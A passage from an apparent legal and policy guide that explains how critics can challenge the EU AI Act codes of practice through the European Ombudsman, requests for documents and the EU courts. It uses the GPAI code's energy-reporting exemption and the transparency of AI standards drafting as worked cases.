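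Asking for documents as well often makes sense. Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's law on public access to documents, lets people request the papers behind a code, such as minutes and contracts. Complainants can use these as evidence, and can also complain if the Commission refuses to release them.

### From the first letter to a special report

Complainants must first write to the Commission so that it can put the matter right. An email to the AI Office is enough if it identifies the problem and says what the Office should do about it. Under its own code of good administrative behaviour, which The Brussels Times' *European Ombudsman at a crossroads* mentions, the Commission should answer letters within 15 working days. If it doesn't, the complainant can complain about the silence as well.

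The complaint must reach the Ombudsman within two years of the day the complainant learned of the facts. Someone who read the GPAI code when it came out on 10 July 2025 therefore has until 10 July 2027 to complain about how the AI Office ran the drafting. For the Commission's assessment of the code, published three weeks later, the deadline is 1 August 2027.

The Ombudsman then checks whether the complaint is admissible. It must come from an EU citizen, or from a person or organisation based in the EU, and it must concern an EU institution. The Ombudsman cannot examine facts that are before a court or that a court has already ruled on.

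An admissible complaint can still fail if the Ombudsman sees too little reason to investigate. In 2025 someone complained that the Commission's method for measuring pesticide risks was inaccurate and wanted it corrected. That November, the European Ombudsman's *Decision concerning complaint 2894/2025/KR against the European Commission* (2025) found "insufficient grounds to open an inquiry". A complaint that only asks for a better code could easily get the same response. It has a better chance if it also shows that the Commission ignored a specific conflict with the Act, gave poor reasons or broke its own rules.

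If the Ombudsman opens an inquiry, the Commission has to cooperate. The Ombudsman can send it written questions, inspect its files, including confidential ones, and have staff meet its officials. At any point the Ombudsman can propose a solution that would satisfy both sides. In early 2026, for example, the Council reassessed some documents it had withheld and released them in full during an inquiry, according to a note by the Council of the European Union (2026). The Ombudsman then closed the case.

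If there is no solution and the Ombudsman finds maladministration, the Ombudsman usually makes a formal recommendation, and the Commission has three months to reply in detail. The Ombudsman then closes the case with a decision, which may confirm the finding or suggest improvements. In important cases the Ombudsman can also send Parliament a special report, as happened in 2023 over the Commission's delays in answering document requests. Parliament can respond with a hearing or a resolution but cannot make the recommendation binding.

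A dispute about urgent legislation shows how long these steps take. On 18 April 2025 eight organisations complained that the Commission had rushed its proposal to relax the rules on corporate sustainability, according to ClientEarth, one of the eight. The Ombudsman's staff met Commission officials on 16 June, according to the published meeting report (European Ombudsman, 2025). The European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission's compliance with 'Better Regulation' rules* (2025), which also covered two similar complaints, followed in November.

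The Commission accepted that it should record and explain any future departure from its rules on preparing legislation, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*. That may help people affected by later proposals, but it did not oblige the Commission to start again on the proposal the organisations had complained about.

Complainants should expect to wait, because the European Ombudsman has only about 75 staff. The office received nearly 3,500 complaints in 2025, 54% more than in 2024, partly because AI chatbots had told people to complain there. Many of these complaints fell outside its remit. It opened 480 inquiries in response to complaints that year and closed 398, so the backlog grew.

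### What the Ombudsman cannot do

The Ombudsman cannot annul the Commission's assessment of a code, rewrite the code, impose a fine or award damages. It cannot investigate companies, so a complaint about what Google or Mistral does under the code would be inadmissible. It also cannot investigate the independent experts who wrote the code, although it can examine how the AI Office chose and supervised them. Complaints about the AI Act itself belong with Parliament's Committee on Petitions.

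The Ombudsman is also cautious about questioning technical and political judgements. If the Commission has examined a question and given a reasonable explanation, the Ombudsman will normally not challenge its conclusion, even if other experts disagree. A complaint that the safety and security chapter requires too few tests is therefore weaker than one that the Commission refused to consider whether it requires enough.

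The Commission can ignore even a finding of maladministration. A journalist asked it for a 2023 report in which the platform X assessed its own risks under the Digital Services Act. The Commission refused to consider releasing the report, arguing that disclosure could harm X's commercial interests, a current investigation and an independent audit, according to Digital Watch's *European Ombudsman criticises Commission over X risk report access*.

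Anjinho recommended that the Commission assess the report with the aim of giving the widest possible access, including to passages that X had blacked out in its own published version. The Commission did not follow the recommendation, according to an official notice relayed by amministrativo.it (2026). Anjinho closed the inquiry on 7 May 2026, about 20 months after it began, and confirmed the finding of maladministration, according to Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman confirms maladministration by Commission*. The journalist could take the complaint no further with the Ombudsman.

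A complaint to the Ombudsman does not extend the deadline for going to court. The time limit for asking the EU courts to annul a decision is two months, much shorter than a typical inquiry, so anyone who may want to sue has to decide about that first.

### The energy-consumption case

The best test of this route so far is a complaint by Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, about one item in the GPAI code. Under Annex XI of the Act, a provider's technical documentation must include the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model". *Energy and resource efficiency*, published by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains that a provider that does not know the figure may estimate it from the computing resources it used.

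The code's documentation form also asks for energy consumption. But according to the Green Software Foundation, a provider need not give a figure if it lacks "critical information from compute or hardware provider". This exception could often apply, because many developers train their models in data centres they don't own.

The exemption is hard to reconcile with Annex XI, which already sets out what to do when the figure is unknown. Suppose a provider used 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations to train a model, and its chips performed 300 billion operations for each joule of electricity. Training would have taken about 3.3 × 10<sup>13</sup> joules, or 9.3 gigawatt-hours. If the chips were only half as efficient, it would have taken 18.5 gigawatt-hours.

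The Act calls for an estimate, but the form lets a provider leave the figure out. The argument for this exemption is that a provider that knows nothing about the chips' efficiency could be wrong by a large factor, and a bad estimate may mislead. But such a provider can still give a range and explain its assumptions.

Lagodinsky wrote to Commissioner Virkkunen on 29 July 2025, 19 days after the code came out. He called the exemption a last-minute loophole and urged the Commission to fix it in its assessment, according to *EU lawmaker slams AI Act's code of practice over energy consumption 'loophole'* (Bertuzzi, 2025). If the drafters did add it at the last minute, participants could not comment on it, because the last public draft dated from March.

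Three days later, the Commission and the AI Board found the code adequate. The Commission told Lagodinsky that it could only decide whether the code as a whole was adequate and could not amend it. Lagodinsky then complained to the Ombudsman, arguing that the exemption violated the Act and made the duty unenforceable, as Bertuzzi reported in *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application* (2025).

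| Date | Step | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 29 July 2025 | Lagodinsky writes to Virkkunen | – |
| 1 August 2025 | The Commission and the AI Board publish their positive assessments | 3 days |
| 30 October 2025 | Bertuzzi reports the complaint to the Ombudsman | 90 days |
| 19 February 2026 | The Ombudsman opens an inquiry | 112 days |
| 20 March 2026 | Latest date the Ombudsman sets for a first meeting with the Commission | 29 days |
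| 27 July 2026 | The Commission loses the power to approve codes by implementing act | 129 days |
| 8 October 2026 | The Ombudsman announces that the inquiry is closed | 73 days |

Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies* gives the inquiry's number as 3162/2025/MIK. The European Ombudsman's *What's new* gives its official title as "How the European Commission assessed energy consumption provisions of the Code of Practice". The Ombudsman was thus investigating the Commission's assessment, an administrative act, and not the wording that independent experts had chosen. Other complainants could likewise direct their complaints at the Commission's assessment.

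The European Ombudsman asked the Commission to respond to the specific concerns about energy reporting and to explain why it thought it could not assess individual elements of the code. The Ombudsman also asked how the Commission would decide whether to approve the code by implementing act. Lagodinsky had suggested this approval so that the code would apply uniformly across the EU.

That suggestion fitted badly with the rest of the complaint, because approval would also have given the disputed exemption general validity unless the drafters removed it first. The European Parliament and Council abolished the approval power in July 2026, before the Ombudsman announced an outcome, so the third question no longer mattered in practice.

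In a similar case, the Ombudsman examined whether the Commission had enough scientific evidence for its proposal to reduce the protection of wolves. By the time the inquiry closed, Parliament had already voted for the change under an emergency procedure, according to The Brussels Times' *How the European Ombudsman closed an inquiry on the protection of wolves*. An inquiry does not suspend the legislative process, so legislators can vote on a proposal before the inquiry ends.

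Anjinho closed the energy inquiry by encouraging the Commission to fulfil the Act's objectives on energy data, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026). This was milder than a formal recommendation, which would have kept the case open and required a detailed reply. More than 14 months after the first letter, Lagodinsky had obtained official attention to the problem and public support for the Act's aims, but the Ombudsman could not give him what the letter had asked for, a code without the exemption.

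The Commission may yet deal with the matter through a framework for measuring the energy consumption of general-purpose models, and possibly an energy label. It has consulted companies on how to measure this consumption and wants to use their answers in that work, according to Digital Watch's *Consultation opens on measuring AI energy consumption and emissions in the EU*. An agreed method would make it harder for providers to argue that they cannot produce an estimate. People who want better energy data should probably focus on the Commission's measurement work.

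### The consultancies and the AI standards

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's 2025 complaint about the consultancies has had no visible result. According to The Brussels Times, Anjinho named three ongoing inquiries about AI when she presented the office's annual report for 2025 to Parliament's Committee on Petitions, and an inquiry into this complaint was not among them. The Ombudsman may have declined to open an inquiry or may already have closed the case.

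The Ombudsman does deal with conflicts of interest in AI policy. In November 2026 the office published *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations* (2026), a case about a complaint by four civil society organisations. They allege a conflict of interest in the appointment of the Commission's special envoy for industrial AI.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, got much further with a complaint about AI standards. Two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing harmonised standards for the AI Act at the Commission's request. Their joint committee, JTC 21, publishes neither its minutes nor a list of its members. The group complained on 16 July 2025, and the Ombudsman opened an inquiry on 26 September, according to *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* (European Ombudsman, 2025).

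The Commission had told the campaigners that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produced or how. It also said that data protection and copyright prevented wider publication of the minutes. The European Ombudsman, Anjinho, replied in her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the Commission's denial of responsibility seemed hard to reconcile with recent case law. The Court of Justice has held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the Commission must monitor the work on them in detail.

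Anjinho sent the Commission 13 questions and asked to inspect documents, including a list of the committee's members and their employers. The Commission replied on 12 February 2026, four weeks after the date she had set. It explained how it monitors the work, what its officials do in the committee and how it tries to include more people. It also provided the documents, including some from the standards bodies.

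But the Commission left important points about transparency unresolved. Anjinho asked for a meeting before 16 June in a second letter on 30 April, the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. She wanted to know whether the Commission had legal means to make the standards bodies more open, and how it would handle requests for documents about their work. The Court had found an overriding public interest in disclosing finished standards, but it had not ruled on agendas, minutes or lists of participants.

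On 27 November 2026, more than 16 months after the complaint, Anjinho asked the Commission to ensure more transparency from the standards bodies, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The Commission can still refuse, but the campaigners have obtained a detailed public account from an institution that at first denied responsibility, and the Ombudsman's support for more openness.

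A similar complaint about a code would have a stronger basis. The AI Office itself organised the drafting of the GPAI code, so the Commission could hardly deny responsibility for the procedure or blame a private body's confidentiality rules.

The third AI inquiry concerned outside experts who use AI when assessing applications for EU funding. In October 2026 Anjinho asked the Commission to keep better records of this, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission to improve recording of AI use* (2026). All three inquiries led to a request about the Commission's own conduct. Such requests are most useful to people who want the next code drafted more openly.

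### How to ask for documents

Any EU citizen, and any person or organisation based in the EU, may ask the Commission for documents it holds, including those it received from others, such as companies' comments on a draft code. The requester does not have to give reasons, but must describe the documents precisely enough for officials to find them.

The Commission has 15 working days from registering a request for documents to answer it, and in exceptional cases it can take another 15. If it refuses, the requester has 15 working days to send a confirmatory application, which asks the Commission to reconsider. The same time limits apply to the second answer. If the Commission refuses again or does not reply in time, the requester can complain to the Ombudsman or go to the General Court.

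Regulation 1049/2001 allows refusals only on certain grounds. These are the likeliest for documents about a code:

| Ground | Documents it might affect |
|---|---|
| Commercial interests | Companies' comments on drafts; reports that signatories send to the AI Office about their models |
| Inspections, investigations and audits | Files on a company that the AI Office is examining |
| Legal advice | The AI Office's advice to the chairs on what the Act requires |
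| The institution's decision-making | Internal drafts of an assessment; exchanges with the AI Board |
| Privacy | Names and contact details of individual participants |

Even when one of the first four grounds applies, the Commission must release a document if there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. Under the privacy ground, however, someone who wants personal data must show that they need it for a specific purpose in the public interest, so giving reasons helps here. The Commission must also consider releasing part of a document, for example with the names removed.

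The Commission normally has to examine each document before refusing access to it. For some kinds of file, it may instead rely on a general presumption that disclosure would cause harm. It did this with X's risk report, and Anjinho objected that it should have assessed the report individually. The Commission will probably respond similarly to requests for the reports that signatories send under the safety and security chapter, because these also contain business secrets and may be relevant to an investigation.

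The Ombudsman is good at ending delays. In June 2025 someone complained that the Commission had not decided in time on a request for the Spanish version of its guidelines on prohibited AI practices. The Commission answered during the inquiry, and the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's failure to take a final decision* (2025) closed the case as settled in October. A complaint about a late answer on a Digital Services Act consultation took from 8 March to 20 May 2026, according to the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's failure to take a final decision* (2026). Both inquiries dealt only with the missing reply, not with whether the Commission should release the documents.

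### Requests about the GPAI code

In December 2025 an academic asked the AI Office for a large set of documents about the drafting of the GPAI code, including lists of participants, written comments and papers describing the consultancies' tasks. The Commission registered the request on 8 December, so its reply was due by 8 January 2026. It extended the deadline to 29 January but did not reply until 10 February.

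In its reply, the Commission asked the academic to explain the purpose of the request and to limit it to 15 documents. The Regulation does not require requesters to state a purpose and, as the academic pointed out, it sets no limit of 15. It does allow an institution to look for a "fair solution" with someone who asks for a very large number of documents. The academic sent a shorter list and offered to accept only part of some categories. The Commission later sent at least three more messages with 17 attachments in all, some of which may have been covering letters.

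The exchange is useful to others because it shows roughly what the Commission holds:

- a list of the organisations that took part and a list of all participants
- minutes of five workshops
- about 1,000 feedback forms on the three drafts
- eight documents about the contractors' work, including the contract, progress reports and a final report
- the 427 submissions to the first public consultation

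The lists, the minutes and the contractors' documents come to 15, the number the Commission was willing to handle. They are the most useful papers for a complaint about the drafting. If the workshops for model providers are among the five, an organisation that had no access to them could use the minutes to check what it missed. The contractors' reports could show whether the consultancies only organised meetings or also summarised comments for the chairs, which matters for the alleged conflicts of interest.

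Documents will not reveal everything, because some of the drafting took place in conversations, which the chairs' five-year confidentiality declaration covers until July 2030. There is a reasonable case for some confidentiality, since companies may speak more openly about weaknesses in their models if they know the chairs will not repeat what they say. But five years is a long time for a code that the Commission expects to update every two years.

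The declaration binds the chairs but does not change the Commission's duties. If a chair emailed the AI Office about the wording of the code, anyone can request that email, and the Commission can withhold it only on the grounds in the Regulation. Such requests do not cover notes the chairs kept for themselves. Researchers can also ask the AI Office to let a chair speak about a particular point, and if it refuses without a good reason, they can complain to the Ombudsman.

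A complaint to the Ombudsman must be made within two years of the day the complainant learned of the facts. So if a chair reveals in July 2030 that the AI Office treated some participants unfairly, people who had not known about it can still complain until July 2032.

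## Going to court

Unlike the Ombudsman, the EU courts can annul what the Commission has done, and the Commission must then comply with the judgment. But by early December 2026 there was no known court case about either code of practice, or about the assessments that found the codes adequate, so lawyers have to argue from judgments on comparable documents, such as Commission recommendations, banking guidelines and technical standards.

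Given those judgments, a direct challenge to the assessment of the GPAI code would probably have failed, and the deadline for bringing one passed in October 2025. Indirect challenges are still possible in disputes about something else, such as a fine or a national authority's decision, if the code or its assessment affects the outcome.

Companies, individuals and governments normally sue the Commission in the General Court. The losing side can appeal on points of law to the Court of Justice, which may set aside the General Court's decision (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Judicial activities*). The Court of Justice also answers questions from national courts. Neither court charges fees, but private applicants need a lawyer, and the loser usually pays the other side's costs.

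### Whether the assessment has binding effects

Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the EU courts annul acts of EU institutions. Independent experts wrote the GPAI code, so the code is not such an act. The natural act to challenge is the opinion of 1 August 2025, in which the Commission found the code adequate. Under the 2024 version of the AI Act, annulling that opinion would have been enough to remove the code's status, because the code needed a positive assessment from both the AI Office and the AI Board.

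But Article 263 excludes "recommendations and opinions". The courts look at a document's effects, so the Commission's choice of the word "opinion" does not settle whether the document can be challenged. The courts took this approach in three cases where governments challenged documents that the Commission described as non-binding.

France won the first of these cases, *France v Commission* (C-57/95), in 1997. The Commission had proposed a directive on how pension funds may invest, and had withdrawn it when the governments could not agree. It then published a communication with similar content, which it presented as an explanation of the existing Treaty rules. The Court of Justice found that the communication was worded as commands and contained duties that were not in the Treaty. It annulled the communication because the Commission had no power to create those duties.

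Germany lost *Germany v Commission* (T-258/06) in 2010. The Commission had published a communication on public contracts that the EU's procurement directives do not fully cover, for example because they are too small. Germany argued that the Commission was creating new rules, such as a duty to advertise these contracts. The General Court compared the disputed passages with the Treaty and earlier judgments, found no new rules in them and dismissed the case as inadmissible.

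In *Belgium v Commission* (C-16/16 P), Belgium challenged a 2014 recommendation on protecting people who gamble online. It called the text a "hidden directive", meant to harmonise how the Treaty's rules on establishment and services apply to gambling. It also argued that the text had indirect legal effects, because member states must cooperate loyally with the EU and national courts must take recommendations into account, and that the Dutch and German versions used more commanding language. In its *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2018), the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected all of these arguments. A document can be annulled only if its content, its context and the institution's powers show that it is meant to have binding effects. The Court left an exception for texts that are recommendations in name only.

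The Court added that a recommendation does not become open to challenge just because the institution allegedly broke rules or principles in adopting it. So even if the AI Office unlawfully treated people who felt excluded from the drafting of the GPAI code, that would not let them challenge the assessment.

The assessment does have more legal weight than the gambling recommendation, because the Act required it and provides that, as a result, signatories may use the code to demonstrate compliance. Morais Leitão's *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) explains that the assessment of the content-labelling code also lets companies rely on that code whichever national authority supervises them.

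Still, this is probably not enough. Following a code is only evidence of compliance, and the Commission or a national authority can reject it in a particular case. The assessment made it easier for signatories to show compliance, but it added no legal duties for companies that refuse to sign. Those companies must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", as every provider would have to if there were no approved code.

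In 2026 the legislators said that codes have "limited legal effect". Either side could use this statement, because it acknowledges a legal effect but calls it limited. The General Court would more likely have dismissed a challenge than heard it, but the question is open enough that a government with a serious objection could reasonably have brought one.

The French victory does little to help critics of the GPAI code. France won because the Commission had written new duties itself and presented them as existing law. Outside experts wrote the GPAI code's commitments, companies chose whether to accept them, and the Commission only judged that they "adequately" cover the Act. All three governments also complained that the Commission was demanding too much, so none of the cases helps someone who thinks a code demands too little.

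### Who could have sued

If the assessment did have binding effects, member states, Parliament and the Council could have challenged it without showing that it affected them. Everyone else would have had to meet one of two tests, because the Commission did not address the assessment to anyone in particular.

The stricter test requires direct and individual concern. It comes from a 1963 case brought by Plaumann, a German importer of clementines. Plaumann lost because anyone could have gone into the same business, so nothing set the company apart from other possible importers. The easier test applies to "regulatory acts", which are general acts other than legislation. Applicants need to show only direct concern, provided that the act affects them without further measures. Direct concern means that the act itself changes their legal position.

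| Applicant | Chance of having standing in 2025 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rightsholder | Very low | The assessment leaves copyright, and the right to sue over infringements, as they were |
| NGO | Very low | An interest in the subject is not enough |
| Signatory | Low | It gains from a positive assessment, so annulment would not help it |
| Non-signatory, such as Meta | Low | The assessment adds nothing to its duties |
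| Member state | Certain, if the assessment has binding effects | It does not have to show any concern |

An NGO can normally sue only if its members could have sued, or if EU law gives it procedural rights of its own. Taking part in drafting the GPAI code does not give it such rights. Under Article 56(3), civil society organisations "may support the process", but they have no right to take part on particular terms.

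Under a special procedure, environmental groups can ask the Commission to review an act that may breach environmental law, and can go to court if they are unhappy with the answer. A group might have used this procedure to challenge the GPAI code's treatment of energy consumption. But it covers only acts with legal effects, so the same obstacle applies, and the request must be made within eight weeks.

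Meta, which did not sign the code, could have argued that the Commission's assessment gave competitors that signed an easier way to comply. In 2018 the Court of Justice let a private school in Rome, Scuola Elementare Maria Montessori, bring a similar challenge to a Commission decision that spared its church-run competitors from repaying unlawful tax breaks. The weakness in Meta's case is that it could have had the same advantage by signing.

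If the Commission withdrew its positive assessment of a code, a signatory would lose a recognised way of demonstrating compliance. That is a much clearer change in its legal position than anything that happened in August 2025, so it would have a good chance of getting a hearing. Companies could also challenge common rules directly if the rules applied to them without further measures, because common rules are binding. The Commission therefore faces a greater risk of litigation if it corrects a code than if it leaves the code alone.

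### When the deadlines expired

An applicant has two months to bring a case from the day the institution publishes the act. The General Court's rules add ten days for distance, even for applicants in Luxembourg, where the Court sits. If the last day falls on a weekend or a public holiday, the deadline moves to the next working day. The time limit keeps running during the Court's summer break.

| Step | GPAI code | Content-labelling code |
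|---|---|---|
| Publication of the Commission's opinion | 1 August 2025 | 9 July 2026 |
| Two months later | 1 October 2025 | 9 September 2026 |
| Ten more days | Saturday 11 October 2025 | Saturday 19 September 2026 |
| Last day to sue | Monday 13 October 2025 | Monday 21 September 2026 |

The filing deadline for the labelling code is somewhat uncertain. Morais Leitão, a Portuguese law firm, dates the Commission's opinion to 8 July 2026, while the European Outdoor Group gives 9 July as the day of publication. Time runs from publication, but a careful lawyer would have assumed the earlier date and filed by Friday 18 September.

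The General Court adds another 14 days when the deadline runs from publication in the Official Journal, but not when it runs from publication on a website. Article 56(6) of the 2024 Act (reproduced in SpringLex, 2024) required the AI Office and the Board to publish their assessments but did not specify where. Even with the extra 14 days, the deadline for the GPAI code would have been 27 October 2025.

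Sergey Lagodinsky's complaint to the Ombudsman about energy consumption became public on 30 October 2025, by which time it was too late to sue as well.

A new assessment would start a new two-month period. The first update of the GPAI code is due by the summer of 2027, and the Commission will have to assess the revised text. Repeating the 2025 assessment would not reopen the deadline, because the courts do not accept challenges to an act that only confirms an earlier one. For the period to restart, the Commission would have to re-examine the matter in light of new facts. Critics who ask for a reassessment therefore have another reason to offer new evidence.

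### Suing the Commission for doing nothing

Article 265 of the Treaty allows an action against an institution that has unlawfully failed to act. The applicant must first ask the institution to do something specific. If the institution does not state its position within two months, the applicant has another two months to sue, plus the ten days added for distance. For example, if a request reached the Commission on 1 February 2027, the Commission would have until 1 April to state its position, and the applicant could sue until 11 June.

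The Commission can usually end such a case by answering, even if it refuses. The applicant may then seek annulment of the refusal, but only if the requested act could itself have been challenged. A refusal to reassess a code would therefore raise the same doubts as the original assessment. Private applicants also cannot use Article 265 to obtain a recommendation or an opinion, although governments and Parliament can.

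Most claims about the codes would fail because the Commission can choose whether to act. *Star Fruit* (247/87), decided in 1989, is the standard example. A Belgian banana trader sued the Commission for not taking France to court over its rules on banana imports. The Court of Justice rejected the case because the Commission may decide for itself whether to bring such proceedings, and nobody can force it to.

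Sweden succeeded in 2015 because the Commission had no choice about whether to act. The EU's law on biocides (products such as disinfectants and insect repellents) required the Commission to set criteria by 13 December 2013 for identifying chemicals that disrupt hormones. The Commission missed the deadline, partly because it wanted to assess the economic impact first. In *Sweden v Commission* (T-521/14), the General Court held that the duty was clear and that the Commission had broken it.

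Little in the AI Act's rules on codes resembles the duty in the Swedish case. Article 56(9), as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, says the Commission "may" provide common rules, and the AI Office has similar freedom over reviews. The Act requires monitoring but sets no fixed interval, so an applicant would probably have to show that the Commission had done none for a long time.

The Commission's clearest duty is to assess a finished code and publish the result. If it received a revised code and never assessed it, a member state or Parliament would have a credible case. If they won, the Commission would have to assess the code, but it would still decide whether the code was adequate.

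### Reaching the assessment through a national court

Under Article 267 of the Treaty, a national court can ask the Court of Justice what EU law means or whether an EU act is valid. It can ask about non-binding acts too, so this is the most promising way to get the assessment of a code before a judge.

The leading case began in France. In March 2016 the European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency, issued guidelines on how banks should design and sell products to consumers. In September 2017 the French banking supervisor, the ACPR, announced that it complied with the guidelines and that they applied to the institutions it supervises. The French banking federation, the FBF, asked France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, to annul this announcement, arguing that the EBA had no power to issue the guidelines. The Conseil d'État referred the question to the EU's Court of Justice.

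In *Fédération bancaire française (FBF) v Autorité de contrôle prudentiel et de résolution* (2021), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that nobody could bring an annulment action against the guidelines because they were not binding. Supervisors could depart from them if they gave reasons. But the Court could still review the guidelines' validity at a national court's request. The federation did not have to show direct and individual concern, because national law decides who may sue in a national court. The dispute only had to be genuine, and the validity of the guidelines had to be relevant to the dispute.

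The Court also insisted on a strict review, even though the guidelines were not binding. It did so because the legislators had precisely defined the EBA's power and because guidelines can lead banks to change their practices significantly. Michal Bobek, the Advocate General who advised the Court, had thought the EBA lacked the power to issue them (*Opinion of Advocate General Bobek*, 2021). The judges disagreed and upheld the guidelines, three years and eight months after the federation first went to court.

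An applicant can't use this route to get around a missed deadline if it could clearly have sought annulment in time. The Court set this rule in 1994 in a case about TWD, a German textile company that had ignored a Commission decision on state aid and later tried to attack it in a German court. It is very doubtful that any company or NGO could have challenged the assessment of the GPAI code directly, so the rule should not stop them from questioning it this way now.

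#### Disputes about labelling

The content-labelling code is more likely to be the subject of such a case. Under the amended Article 75 on EUR-Lex, the AI Office has exclusive powers over a deployer only if it also provides the system or belongs to the same group as the provider, so national authorities supervise most deployers, such as broadcasters and advertisers. These authorities can investigate signatories and may ask non-signatories for a detailed comparison of their own measures with the code, according to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026).

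An authority might order a broadcaster that has not signed the code to change its labels for deep fakes because they are less visible than the code requires. If the broadcaster thinks its labels satisfy Article 50, it can challenge the order in a national court. That court can ask the Court of Justice what Article 50 requires and, if the authority relied on the Commission's assessment, whether that assessment is valid.

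Civil society groups could use the same route where national law lets them challenge an authority's decision or its refusal to act. These laws vary considerably between member states, so a group with partners in several of them would benefit from comparing the rules before choosing where to sue.

#### Disputes about general-purpose models

For the GPAI code there is usually no national decision to challenge, since only the Commission enforces Articles 53 and 55. The question would have to come up in a private dispute. For example, the software company that cannot get error rates for Hungarian from its model provider could sue for breach if their contract obliges the provider to comply with the AI Act. The provider would then rely on the completed form and the Commission's assessment.

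The national court could then ask the Court of Justice whether the assessment is valid, but asking what Article 53 means would probably be more useful. If the Court ruled that "capabilities and limitations" include error rates by language, every provider would have to supply them, regardless of what the form requires. The Court would not need to rule on the code, and the Commission could hardly keep treating that part of the form as sufficient.

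A rightsholder suing a developer for copyright infringement could also ask the national court to refer a question about the code. But the court would need reason to think the answer affected the case. Since following the code does not show compliance with copyright law, a court could decide most infringement claims without considering the code.

#### What a reference can achieve

The parties can propose questions, but the national judge decides whether to refer them. When the French banking federation returned to the Conseil d'État to challenge EBA guidelines again, the judges this time decided the case without a reference (Quelhas, *The hazards of ESAs guidelines judicial review*). A national court may reject an argument that an EU act is invalid, but only the EU courts can declare the act invalid.

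If the Court of Justice reviewed the assessment of a code, it might be less strict than in the banking case. Under Article 56(6), the Commission assesses whether a code "covers" certain duties, which leaves more room for judgement than the detailed limits on the EBA's powers. On technical matters, the EU courts generally look for obvious errors, missing reasons and relevant facts that the institution ignored. A challenge to the energy-consumption exemption would be well suited to such a review, because a judge can compare the code's form with the list in Annex XI, but a claim that the safety and security chapter requires too few tests would be poorly suited to it.

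A ruling that the assessment was invalid would not change the code's text. Signatories would lose the code as a recognised way of demonstrating compliance until the Commission made a new, lawful assessment. For critics who want a stronger text, winning would be useful because this loss would put pressure on the companies and the AI Office to revise the code.

### Whether a code is part of EU law

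Two judgments on harmonised standards are relevant to how the courts would treat a text written by outside experts. In the first case, the builder of a youth centre in Dublin, James Elliott Construction, blamed cracks in the floors and ceilings on crushed stone it had bought from Irish Asphalt, and sued the supplier for breach of contract. The contract referred to a European standard for such stone, and the Irish Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret that standard.

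In *James Elliott* (C-613/14), the Court of Justice held in 2016 that it could interpret a harmonised standard in a preliminary ruling. The standard was part of EU law because a private standards body had written it at the Commission's request and under its supervision, and because it had legal effects through the Commission's publication of its reference in the Official Journal. The Court also held that the standard did not bind the Irish court in deciding whether a supplier had broken its contract.

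In *Public.Resource.Org* (C-588/21 P), two non-profit organisations had asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety, which the standards bodies sell. The Commission refused in order to protect the bodies' commercial interests, and the General Court upheld the refusal. In March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned that judgment and annulled the refusal. It held that there was an overriding public interest in disclosure because the standards were part of EU law and people need to know what the law requires of them.

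In an April 2025 Verfassungsblog article, Martin Ebers relied on this line of cases to predict that the Court would also treat the GPAI code as part of EU law. But Ebers assumed that the Commission would approve the code by implementing act and that following it would create a presumption of conformity. Neither happened, so the prediction is less certain than it seemed then.

However, the Commission was more closely involved in the GPAI code than it usually is in a standard, because the AI Office chose and advised the drafters. The Act also makes the code's effect depend on an official assessment, much as a standard's effect depends on publication in the Official Journal. The code should qualify if the Court cares mainly about whether an institution controls the process and gives the text its effect, but not if the presumption of conformity is essential. The Court's reasoning in *James Elliott*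 seems closer to the first approach, but nobody can be sure until a case arrives.

The practical benefit would be modest. National courts could ask the Court of Justice what a commitment in the code means, giving companies and authorities across the EU a common answer. But neither judgment allows anyone to seek the annulment of a text written by private experts, so a critic would still have to challenge the Commission's assessment.

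*Public.Resource.Org* also shows that outsiders have their best chance of winning in court when they challenge a refusal to release documents. If the Commission refuses a request twice, it addresses the second refusal to the requester, who therefore clearly has standing to challenge it, and the refusal clearly has binding effects. The requester has two months and ten days to go to the General Court. The codes are already public, and the Court's reasoning about access to the law does not automatically extend to drafts or minutes. But a researcher who wants the contractors' reports on the GPAI code, for example, could at least get a judge to examine the Commission's reasons for withholding them.

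### Challenging a fine or another decision against a company

A company that the Commission fines can challenge the fine in court. All the Commission's decisions under the Act are open to review, according to a recital reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, so a company could also go to court before any fine, for instance to challenge a binding decision ordering it to hand over information.

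Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a model provider first receives the Commission's preliminary findings and can respond to them. If the Commission then imposes a fine, the Court has "unlimited jurisdiction" to review it. The judges can replace the Commission's figure with their own, including a higher one, so a company takes some risk by suing.

In such a case the company can also use a plea of illegality under Article 277 of the Treaty to challenge the general act on which the decision is based, even after the deadline for challenging that act directly has passed. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (C-189/02 P), a 2005 case about a cartel of heating-pipe makers, the Court of Justice accepted that companies could bring such a plea against the Commission's guidelines on calculating fines. The guidelines were not strictly law, but the Commission had bound itself to follow them unless it had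 good reasons not to. The companies still lost, because the Court found the guidelines lawful.

A plea against the assessment of the GPAI code would need a direct link between the assessment and the fine. Suppose the Commission used the code as its benchmark and fined a non-signatory for not letting outsiders evaluate its model. The company could argue that the assessment was unlawful because the code requires more than the Act does. But it would be simpler and stronger to argue that Article 55 does not require external evaluation. The Court would have to decide what Article 55 requires in either case, and its answer would settle Ebers's objection for everyone.

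If the plea succeeded, the Court would disregard the assessment in that case and could cancel the fine. It would not formally annul the assessment, but in practice the Commission could hardly keep relying on it against other companies.

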